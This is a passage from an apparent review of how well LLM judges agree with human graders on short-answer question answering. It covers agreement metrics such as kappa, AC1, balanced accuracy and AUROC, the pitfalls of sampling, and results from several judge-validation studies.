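Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK (for two labels, twice the raw agreement, minus one) and Gwet's AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) also favors AC1, for search results where relevant documents are rare. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on legal document search, argues for AC2, a version of AC1 that can weight disagreements by size.

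For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. This is 0.5 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same, whereas kappa's chance agreement approaches 1. AC1 is 0.83 for the 100 answers and 0.93 for the 1,000.

But the program that accepts everything gets an AC1 of 0.95 on the 1,000 answers, more than the judge. AC1 avoids kappa's collapse by giving full credit for agreeing on the common label, so a judge that never detects the rare label can still score high. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays a similar warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 uses a different model of chance and is not a corrected version of kappa.

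Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, take another route. They recommend measures built only from the two error rates:

Youden's J = 1 − strict error − lenient error

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

The example judge has a J of 0.74 and a balanced accuracy of 0.87 in both samples, while a judge that accepts every answer has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If a judge's error rates are the same for two QA models, the difference it measures between their accuracies is the true difference multiplied by J.

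In one case, two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three random judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the tested models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of these judges were worse than chance, and balanced accuracy's advantage could be larger or smaller among realistic judges.

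Balanced accuracy still needs enough wrong answers to be reliable. A lenient error of 20% measured on 50 wrong answers has a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. The four counts are the most useful thing a paper can publish, since a reader can compute every other measure from them.

#### Restricted samples

The judge's error rates stay the same only if the new answers are as easy to grade as the old ones. A stronger QA model may make subtler mistakes, which would lead the judge to accept a larger share of wrong answers.

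Filtering the sample has a similar effect. Suppose that 40 of the 100 answers match the reference exactly and that the judge and the human accept them all. If a researcher leaves out these easy agreements and grades only the other 60 answers, percent agreement falls from 90% to 83%, kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.67, and the strict error rises from 5.7% to 13.3%, even though the judge's verdicts are the same. A kappa for answers that failed exact match is therefore not comparable with one for all answers.

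Ho and colleagues removed questions with wrong reference answers, which left 161 of 200. This makes sense for a test of answer matching, but it favors the judge by excluding wrong references, which will occur in actual use.

Researchers can also oversample hard cases and correct for it afterwards. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* had people label all 167 answers on which its graders disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831. It weighted each of those 233 by about 3.6 so that together they represented all 831.

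### Graded scores

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. Pearson's r is then a seriously incomplete measure of agreement, because it shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people give four answers 2, 4, 5 and 7 points out of 10 and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7 and 9, r is 1 even though every judge score is two points higher. Stretching or compressing the judge's scale doesn't change r either.

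Han and colleagues use correlation only as a first filter, because a judge can correlate highly with human graders and still disagree with their scores. They describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Their second step checks whether the judge's kappa with human graders is within one standard deviation of the kappas between human graders. Of the 36 judges that passed the correlation filter, nine failed this step. But with three graders per answer, the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so the cut-off is rather unreliable.

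*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports two simpler measures alongside the correlation. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between judge and human scores, and the signed bias is the average gap including its direction. If the two are nearly equal in size, almost all of the error is in one direction. Tiwari also measures agreement separately from self-consistency. One small judge gave exactly the same score in three runs for 97.3% of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human scores.

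On yes/no labels, the signed bias, (b − c)/n, is the error in the QA model's score. In the worked examples, the judge has almost the same error rates on both models, but it scores the weaker one 2 points too high and the stronger one 4.4 points too low.

Kappa can also be used for graded scores, but basic kappa counts any difference between two scores as total disagreement, however small. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more heavily. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap.

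AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits a judge that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 when the human labels are yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Computing it does not require choosing a pass mark, and it does not depend on the share of correct answers. For a judge that outputs only 0 or 1, it equals balanced accuracy.

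AUROC ignores the level of the scores. A judge that gives every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.90 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but at a pass mark of 0.5 it would accept every answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* therefore pairs AUROC with balanced error, which is the mean of lenient error and strict error. Lenient error is the average score of wrong answers, and strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct answers fall below 1. The judge in this example has a lenient error of 0.90 and a strict error of 0.05, so its balanced error is 0.475, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

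### Rankings of QA models

Often a researcher only wants to know which QA model is best. The relevant comparison is then between two rankings, one from the judge's scores and one from the human scores, and the unit is the model instead of the answer. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure this. For k models without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (k(k² − 1))

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

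If a judge ranks five models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Spearman's rho is 0.9 and Kendall's tau is 0.8. The two coefficients are on different scales, so the lower tau does not indicate worse agreement.

A judge can rank models well even if it grades many individual answers wrongly. If it lowers every model's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, a simple check for whether the response contained a reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, although its agreement with people on individual answers was only 0.64 (Scott's pi).

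Few studies rank enough models for a firm result. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 over five models, neither statistically significant. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, occurs by chance 8% of the time. Only identical or exactly reversed rankings pass the usual 5% threshold.

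Rank correlations work less well for individual answers. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that 100 answers graded from 1 to 5 must produce many ties, and that statisticians disagree on how to treat them.

### When people disagree with each other

Elangovan and colleagues focus on uncertain human labels, which can make a judge look as good as a person. One of their tests uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label the same pairs, then split the results by how much the people had agreed. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

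| Sentence pairs | Share of data | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the judge seems to match the human graders. But on pairs that all five graders had labelled the same way, it gave a different label 11% of the time. Its apparent advantage comes from the disputed pairs, where agreement among the graders is low.

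Part of this pattern follows from the method, since alpha between people must be 1 on items where they all agree. The judge's column is more informative, because the judge's mistakes on those items are hard to attribute to ambiguity.

Elangovan and colleagues show that a labeller that answers at random can also seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. When two people disagree on a yes/no item, a coin flip will match each of them half the time, while they never match each other. The researchers therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items. For short answers, this matters most when graders check facts. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, for example, the two graders disagreed on 11% of answers.

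*Tiny Moves* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha partly because earlier work recommends it for judges, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes that recommendation to Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025). But alpha assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that nobody knows the right answers. A study that treats human labels as the truth breaks both assumptions. Correction for chance agreement was also designed for random errors, whereas a language model tends to repeat the same mistake.

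Wrong labels can reverse a comparison between judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge called JEV was 87.5% accurate on 240 answers, and GPT-6 was 86.7% accurate. After people corrected 28 of the labels, GPT-6 led 98.3% to 95.8%. The rechecked labels were not a random sample, and one of the researchers settled the disputes, so the corrected figures are not definitive either.

A more direct approach is to test whether a judge could replace a human grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical procedure for this, but it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among the mixed labels is not meaningfully lower than among the all-human labels. About 100 items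 are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the set-ups. Where people barely agree with each other, a pass presumably means little, for the reasons Elangovan and colleagues give.

### Undefined correlations and repeated questions

Pearson's r does not exist if one of the two variables never changes, because its standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides by it. Ho and colleagues ran into this with Llama 3.1 70B. None of its answers in the human-graded sample equalled a reference, so EM was 0 throughout and its correlation with the human labels was undefined. Their average correlation for EM, 0.22, therefore covers seven QA models, while the judges' averages cover eight. (Kappa would have been 0 in this case.)

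The gap also raises doubt about how the sample was drawn. The same model exactly matched the reference on 61% of the study's roughly 1,000 Quoref questions and 34% of its roughly 1,000 DROP questions. A random sample of 161 questions from the four datasets should therefore have included dozens of exact matches. Perhaps the researchers drew the sample from questions that this model had failed under EM. They report only that the sample kept the original mix of answer types. If easy cases are missing, the judges' correlations may be lower than they would be on all answers.

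Ho and colleagues' 1,288 graded answers are also not 1,288 independent observations. They are eight models' answers to each of 161 questions. An ambiguous question or an odd reference can cause the judge to make the same mistake on all eight, so the ninth answer from a new question is more informative than the eighth from an old one. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

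where s is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same question. If ρ were 0.3, the 1,288 answers would be worth about 415 independent ones. The margin of error on a 90% agreement rate would grow from 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much it varies. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did this with 135 submissions, each with several graded parts. Tiwari instead resampled 300 individual responses, although they came from only 100 questions, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. Another solution is to take only one answer per question, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence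 Selection* did in its main test.

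## How closely judges agree with human graders

On short factual answers, the best judges agree with a human grader about 90% to 95% of the time. Exact match agrees with human graders far less often when QA models answer in free-form text. A judge's agreement with humans depends on the judge, the QA model and the type of answer, and is lowest on partly correct answers.

### Agreement on extractive answers

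Most studies of judges use trivia or search questions that come without a passage. The main experiment on extractive answers, by Ho and colleagues, used 4,193 questions from four datasets: Quoref (1,051), DROP (1,018), HotpotQA (1,124) and 2WikiMultihopQA (1,000). They left out yes/no questions, which string matching grades well enough, and kept every question with a rare answer type so they could compare types.

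Eight open models answered the questions: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen 2 (7B and 72B), Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). Each model was prompted to reason step by step from the passage and put its final answer between tags. Three judges then graded the answers: a later version of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

The human labels are the 1,288 described in the previous section, which cover eight answers to each of 161 questions. The researchers had sampled 50 questions from each dataset, and whoever labelled an answer did not know which model had written it. The table shows how well each grader's verdicts correlated with the human labels. For F1, an answer passes if it scores 0.5 or above.

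| QA model | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.851 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.311 | 0.157 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.592 | 0.244 | 0.126 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.863 | 0.781 | 0.598 | 0.434 | 0.234 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.793 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.848 | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.572 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.908 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.487 | 0.247 |
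| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.945 | 0.876 | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.848 | 0.803 | 0.626 | 0.281 | undefined |
| Average | 0.847 | 0.750 | 0.653 | 0.404 | 0.220 |

For every QA model, every judge agreed with human graders more closely than either string score did. Qwen's lowest correlation (0.723) was higher than F1's highest (0.628). F1 stayed well below the weakest judge at all six pass marks tested, with an average correlation ranging from 0.237 at a mark of 0.8 to 0.451 at 0.3.

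Agreement also depended heavily on which QA model wrote the answers. All three judges did worst on Mixtral's answers, since Mixtral rarely gives a short answer without extra text. A judge validated on one model's answers may therefore be less reliable on another's.

The judges also differed in how many answers they accepted. Across the full 4,193 questions, Qwen gave the lowest score of the three in all 32 combinations of QA model and dataset. Scores averaged 73.5% with Qwen as judge, 79.1% with Llama and 81.8% with Mistral. Since Qwen agreed best with the human labels, the other two were probably too lenient. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B's answers on Quoref scored 57.9% under Qwen and 80.5% under Llama.

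Every judge raised every score above EM, by 15.9 to 81.9 points. The largest rise was Mixtral's on HotpotQA, from 7.1% to 89.0%. The judges also ranked the models differently from EM. Averaged over the four datasets, Qwen 2 72B was fifth of eight under EM, at 33%, but second under all three judges. EM ranked Gemma 2 27B first, while every judge ranked Llama 3.1 70B first.

### Why exact match scored so low

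The figure of 0.220 probably understates how well EM agrees with human graders. As noted in the previous section, none of Llama 3.1 70B's labelled answers matched a reference exactly. The model's average EM over the four datasets is 52%, so a random sample of 161 questions should have included about 80 exact matches.

Ho and colleagues attribute the absence of exact matches to numeric references, to which the model often added a percent sign or a unit. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because only 42 of the 161 questions ask for a number, and 58 ask for a name. Discarding questions with wrong references doesn't explain it either. A model seldom matches a wrong reference, so removing those questions should have raised the share of exact matches.

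The most likely explanation is still that the sample came largely from answers that EM rejects. The other seven models would then have some exact matches, but fewer than usual, which fits their low but defined correlations. This is an inference, since the researchers describe no such filter and an error in scoring this one model would also produce a zero.

If the sample was filtered this way, the filtering would have lowered EM's agreement with human graders much more than the judges'. Suppose a QA model gives 100 answers. Fifty match the reference exactly and are correct, and 25 of the other 50 are also correct. A judge accepts all the exact matches and makes five mistakes on the rest, accepting three wrong answers and rejecting two correct ones. Suppose the filter then removes 40 of the exact matches.

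| Correlation with human labels | All 100 answers | 40 exact matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Judge | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Most of the cases that exact match (EM) gets right are excluded, so its correlation with human graders drops by a third, while the judge's barely changes. The judge's lead grows from 0.29 to 0.45 even though both methods' verdicts stay the same. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a judge agrees with human graders more than EM does, but a poor measure of the size of the difference.

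EM agrees poorly with human graders on unfiltered answers too. In *Judging the Judges*, which used a random sample of trivia questions, EM's Scott's pi with human graders was about 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the best judge.

### Results by answer type

Ho and colleagues sorted the questions into types by their wording. For example, "who" usually signals a name and "how many" a number. The table gives Qwen's correlation with the human labels for each type.

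| Answer type | Questions | Answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 16 | 1.000 |
| Number | 42 | 336 | 0.899 |
| Name | 58 | 464 | 0.862 |
| Other text | 20 | 160 | 0.862 |
| Place | 30 | 240 | 0.771 |
| Job | 9 | 72 | 0.352 |

The results for numbers and names are based on a reasonable number of questions, but the perfect score for dates comes from only two, so it provides very little evidence about dates in general. Numbers are easy to compare once the judge has found them in the sentence, as when the reference is "2" and the candidate is "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made".

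Jobs were the one type on which Qwen did badly. The researchers blame references that list several occupations, since a candidate can then name too many or too few. They give three examples, all of which Qwen accepted and the human grader rejected:

- One question asks what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference is "actor", and the candidate lists actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer.
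- Another asks for the profession of a musician who had worked with Marc Predka. The reference is "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the candidate is only "hip hop artist".
- A third asks what job Michael Nakasone does at a school in Honolulu. The reference is "teaches and conducts", and the candidate is "band director at Punahou School".

The long list in the first example is a poor answer because the question asks only for what the two men had in common. The other two examples are less clear. A band director presumably does teach and conduct, so another human grader might well have agreed with the judge. Each question had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how often that would happen.

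The judge and the human grader may also agree more often than a correlation of 0.352 suggests. Suppose the human accepted 60 of the 72 answers, and the judge accepted 59 of those and 9 of the 12 that the human rejected. They would agree on 62 answers (86%), but the correlation would be only 0.38 because the judge rejected so few answers. Ten disagreements are therefore enough to produce a correlation about this low. All eight models answered the same nine questions, so two awkward reference answers could account for nearly all of those disagreements. Judges may well struggle with jobs, but this sample is too small to show how much.

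### Trivia and search questions

In 2023, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* introduced EVOUNA, a dataset of human-labelled answers, so that researchers could score automatic graders against the labels.

Five systems produced the answers: FiD, which reads retrieved passages, and four products built on OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT, and Bing Chat). *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) reports 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, and the dataset's makers removed those with outdated references. If every system answered every question, there are about 25,000 graded answers.

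Bing Chat often ended its replies by asking whether the user wanted to know more. The researchers deleted these questions during the clean-up because a judge might answer them instead of giving a verdict.

The systems evaluated in EVOUNA are long out of date. Researchers still test judges against its labels, although the 2026 regrading described in the previous section raised doubts about them.

A year later, *Judging the Judges* made a more detailed comparison. The researchers chose trivia because people hardly ever disagree about the answers, so any disagreement between a judge and a human grader is likely to be the judge's error. They asked nine models 400 questions drawn at random from TriviaQA: GPT-4 Turbo, plus base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of Llama 2 in three sizes. (A base model only continues text, while a chat model has also been trained to follow instructions.) People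 graded all 3,600 answers, and then eleven language models and two string-matching rules graded the same answers. The language models replied only "correct" or "incorrect".

Individual human graders had a Scott's pi of 0.96 with the human majority. The closest judges were Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, both at 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. The next best, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.77. Larger models did not always score higher, since Llama 2 scored 0.74 at 13 billion parameters and 0.69 at 70 billion. Llama 3 8B had a pi of only 0.59, although it agreed with people on well over 80% of answers.

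#### High agreement, shifted scores

High agreement did not guarantee accurate scores for the QA models. Judges with a pi above 0.8 still gave some QA models scores up to 5 points away from the human scores, and judges with over 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off.

On a single set of answers, that is impossible. If a judge and a human agree on 90% of answers, they disagree on 10%, and the score can shift by at most 10 points, which happens when all the disagreements go the same way:

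score error = |b − c| / n ≤ (b + c) / n = 1 − percent agreement

Here b and c are the judge's false acceptances and false rejections, as in the previous section. The agreement in the comparison must therefore be an average over all nine QA models, while the score error is for only one of them. A judge that averages 90% agreement might agree with human graders on 95% of one model's answers and only 80% of another's.

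Average agreement is therefore not enough for someone comparing two QA models. They also need to know how well the judge grades each model's answers, particularly if one model writes in an unusual style. Ho and colleagues' results for Mixtral suggest the same.

The best judges' 5-point errors are also large given how rarely these judges disagree with human graders. A pi of 0.88 on this dataset corresponds to roughly 95% agreement, so a judge with about that agreement on a given model could be 5 points off only if nearly all its mistakes were in the same direction.

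### Answers based on documents

Trivia is an easy case, and many systems now answer questions from a company's own documents. Han and colleagues at NVIDIA tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers of this kind. Of these, 346 were answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 342 to questions from HotpotQA, while the rest came from conversations, technical support, and collections of PDFs and corporate records.

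Four language models wrote the answers under three conditions: with no document, with documents retrieved by a search system, and with the right document. That gave the judges a mixture of good answers, near misses and guesses. Three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the reference and the candidate swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

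Human graders agreed with each other less than in the trivia study, with an average kappa of 0.80. Several judges matched or slightly exceeded that figure.

| Judge | Correlation with average human score | Average kappa with each person |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 |
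| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.858 | 0.785 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 |

The researchers call 23 of the judges "human-like" because their kappas with people are close to those between people. They call another four, including the first three in the table, "super-consistent" because these agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. That difference is too small to justify the second label, since with 1,994 answers, a gap of 0.01 in kappa is about the size of the sampling error.

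Model size and release date mattered little. Llama 3.1 405B did slightly worse than the 70-billion-parameter version, and GPT-5's chat model (correlation 0.809) did slightly worse than Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (0.818). The researchers attribute the differences to how the models were trained. Alternatively, many of these judges may be close to the limit set by the human labels. When human graders agree with each other at a kappa of 0.80, a better judge can score only slightly higher.

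### Partly correct answers

Judges are good at spotting an answer that names the wrong thing. They are much worse at grading an answer that has only some of the right information, which was also the problem with jobs.

*Judging the Judges* classified the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model, then counted how many of each kind two of the best judges had marked incorrect. Its example is a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey: Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I.

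| Error | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many items | James I added to the five | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few items | only some of the monarchs | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The last row matters most because answers that were not specific enough were common, while lists with too many or too few items each made up under 3% of the sample. The judges accepted most of the underspecified answers. Whether that is a mistake depends on the guidelines. "Edward" in a list of Tudor monarchs can only be Edward VI, and many teachers would mark it correct. The human graders followed a rule that an answer must contain all the information in the reference, and the judges were more lenient.

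#### Grading each item separately

One remedy is to stop asking for a single verdict on a whole list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, introduced a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. They found that judging a whole list in one go correlated poorly with human grading, because a judge tends to accept a list if most of it looks plausible. Their method has three steps:

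1. A program splits the reference and the candidate into separate items.
2. It pairs each candidate item with at most one reference item, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall.
3. The judge marks each pair correct or incorrect. Any candidate item left without a partner is incorrect.

The program then calculates precision, recall and F1 over whole items instead of words. In one example, a model had to list the four Academy Awards won by "All Quiet on the Western Front". It listed all four and wrongly added a fifth, for visual effects. Precision was 4/5, recall was 4/4, and F1 was 0.89.

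On the job questions, this method would give "hip hop artist" a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. The list of five occupations for "actor" would have a precision of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.33. Partial credit describes both answers better than "correct" or "incorrect".

To validate the method, people graded 3,313 list items written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the human graders on 92.8% of items (kappa 0.793). The program had paired 99.7% of the items correctly, so nearly all the disagreements were about the verdicts.

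A simple word-overlap rule did almost as well on the same items, with 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.735. The gap is much smaller than the one between judges and string matching in Ho and colleagues' study, probably because the models had to write in a fixed list format, so each item was a short phrase much like the reference. Much of a judge's advantage over string matching comes from handling free-form sentences, and it shrinks when researchers control the format.

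Errors on single items also partly cancel out when the researchers average them. Over 571 complete answers, the judge's F1 scores correlated at 0.965 with the human scores, much higher than one would expect from the item-level kappa.

Smaller judges gave similar results. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers with Qwen 3.5 models of 27, 9 and 4 billion parameters. The average F1 was between 0.345 and 0.362, compared with 0.346 under the original judge. This comparison shows agreement only between the judges and doesn't establish that the smaller ones agree with people. GPT-OSS-120B was fairly consistent when it graded three models' answers five times each. Between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score every time, and no model's average moved by more than 0.002.

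#### Questions with two accepted answers

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem, questions on which reliable sources contradict each other. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. The benchmark has 1,094 such questions, and for each one a QA model must list every version of the answer it can from memory. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, gives full credit if the response includes all the recorded versions, partial credit if it includes only some, and no credit if it includes none or clearly endorses a wrong one.

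The judge prompt breaks this decision into small steps. The judge first identifies exactly what the question asks for, such as a date of birth rather than a date of baptism. It then checks each reference answer and notes any real contradiction. The grade follows mechanically from those findings, so the judge doesn't have to form an overall impression of a partly correct answer.

Three graduate students graded answers from four leading models by the same rules.

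| QA model | Full credit, human graders | Full credit, judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 92.8% | 0.866 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | 92.6% | 0.859 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | 90.1% | 0.815 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | 93.4% | 0.877 |

These are good results for a three-way decision about incomplete answers, and the judge ranked the four models in the same order as the human graders did. The results suggest that a strong judge with precise rules can handle partial answers well. But no run used a vaguer prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement is due to the rules and how much to the judge.

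### Lenient and strict judges

Two judges with the same kappa can distort a score in opposite directions, so it matters which kind of mistake a judge makes. *Judging the Judges* has the most detailed evidence. The researchers modelled each judge as giving the right verdict with probability P and otherwise accepting the answer with probability L, whatever its quality. In this model,

lenient error = (1 − P) × L

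strict error = (1 − P) × (1 − L)

The two error rates add up to 1 − P, so P is Youden's J from the previous section. The table converts the published estimates into error rates.

| Judge | Scott's pi | P | L | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
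| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Seven of the eight judges are lenient, the weaker ones much more so. The exception is JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, which rejects a quarter of correct answers. It would underrate a strong QA model, while Mistral, whose pi is almost the same, would overrate a weak one.

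The same researchers also report that the best judges wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accept. This can be true even though the table seems to show the opposite, because the number of mistakes of each kind depends on how many answers are correct. If 300 of 400 answers are correct, GPT-4 Turbo's error rates give 12 false rejections and 9 false acceptances. But the rates for the two Llama 70B judges still imply more false acceptances, so the findings are not fully consistent.

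Other studies disagree about the direction.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | r = 0.85 | lenient on jobs, otherwise unclear |
| *Judging the Judges* | Llama 3 70B | pi = 0.88 | lenient |
| Han and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B | kappa = 0.81 | correlation and kappa do not show it |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | GPT-OSS-120B | kappa = 0.79 | strict, by about 2 points of F1 |
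| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | average kappa = 0.85 | lenient, by 1.4 points |

Agreement figures are similar for judges that are years apart, but this doesn't mean judges have stopped improving, because the newer studies use harder questions and several figures are near the level at which people agree with each other. Some of the remaining disagreement is about grading policy, such as whether to accept "Edward" for "Edward VI", which a more capable model cannot settle without a rule.

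The newer judges make small errors in both directions. Pan and colleagues' judge gave full credit slightly too often for all four QA models. The excess was largest for GPT-5.6-Sol's own answers, at 2.0 points, but the next largest was 1.5, so this is weak evidence of favouritism.

In the list benchmark, the judge was too strict on average, by 1.8 points on simple lists and 2.5 points on lists with extra details for each item. The human score for the detailed lists was only 18.5%, so the judge's score was about a seventh lower. The error also varied by subject, with the judge's F1 5.3 points below the human F1 for places of interest and 0.3 points above it for lifestyle questions.

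## When the reference is incomplete or contradicts what the judge knows

One question in EVOUNA asks for the largest city in Ohio. The reference answer is Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. If a QA model answers "Columbus", the right verdict depends on whether "correct" means agreeing with the reference (the reference standard) or being true (the factual standard).

The two standards give the same verdict on most questions. They differ when the reference is outdated, wrong or missing an acceptable answer, and any verdict the judge gives is then wrong under one of them.

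| Candidate | Judge's verdict | Reference standard | Factual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | accepts | lenient error | right |
| Columbus | rejects | right | strict error |
| Cleveland | accepts | right | lenient error |
| Cleveland | rejects | strict error | right |

Some judge prompts specify whether the judge should rely on the reference or on its own knowledge. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge to use only the information given and no outside knowledge. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), three judges grade mainly from their own knowledge of telecoms and treat the reference as a guide. The widely used SimpleQA prompt tells the judge to compare the answer with the reference, but not what to do if the reference looks wrong.

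The reference standard usually fits extractive question answering, because the task is to find what a passage contains. If an old passage names Cleveland, "Cleveland" is the right reading of it. The factual standard matters more for questions without a passage, and most of the evidence comes from those questions.

### Outdated references

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected the time-sensitive questions in five datasets and searched the web for their current answers in July 2025. The reference answer was out of date for 37% of these questions in TriviaQA and 24% in Natural Questions. The shares for the full datasets are lower because most questions have stable answers.

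The exact figures are doubtful. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, about 10% did not match the evidence. The paper also reports that on 24.06% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions items, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that counts as wrong under the dataset's reference. By the paper's definitions, this can happen only where the reference is outdated, which was 24.19% of items. For both figures to be right, a small model from 2024 would have had to give the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated reference. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes.

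BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with passages. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the references. With the passage, it agreed with the references 12.2 points more often than with current facts. An outdated reference therefore does less harm in a reading test, where the QA model is given the same outdated text. But the judge may reject the QA model's answer because the judge was trained on newer information.

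### Error rates against fact-checked labels

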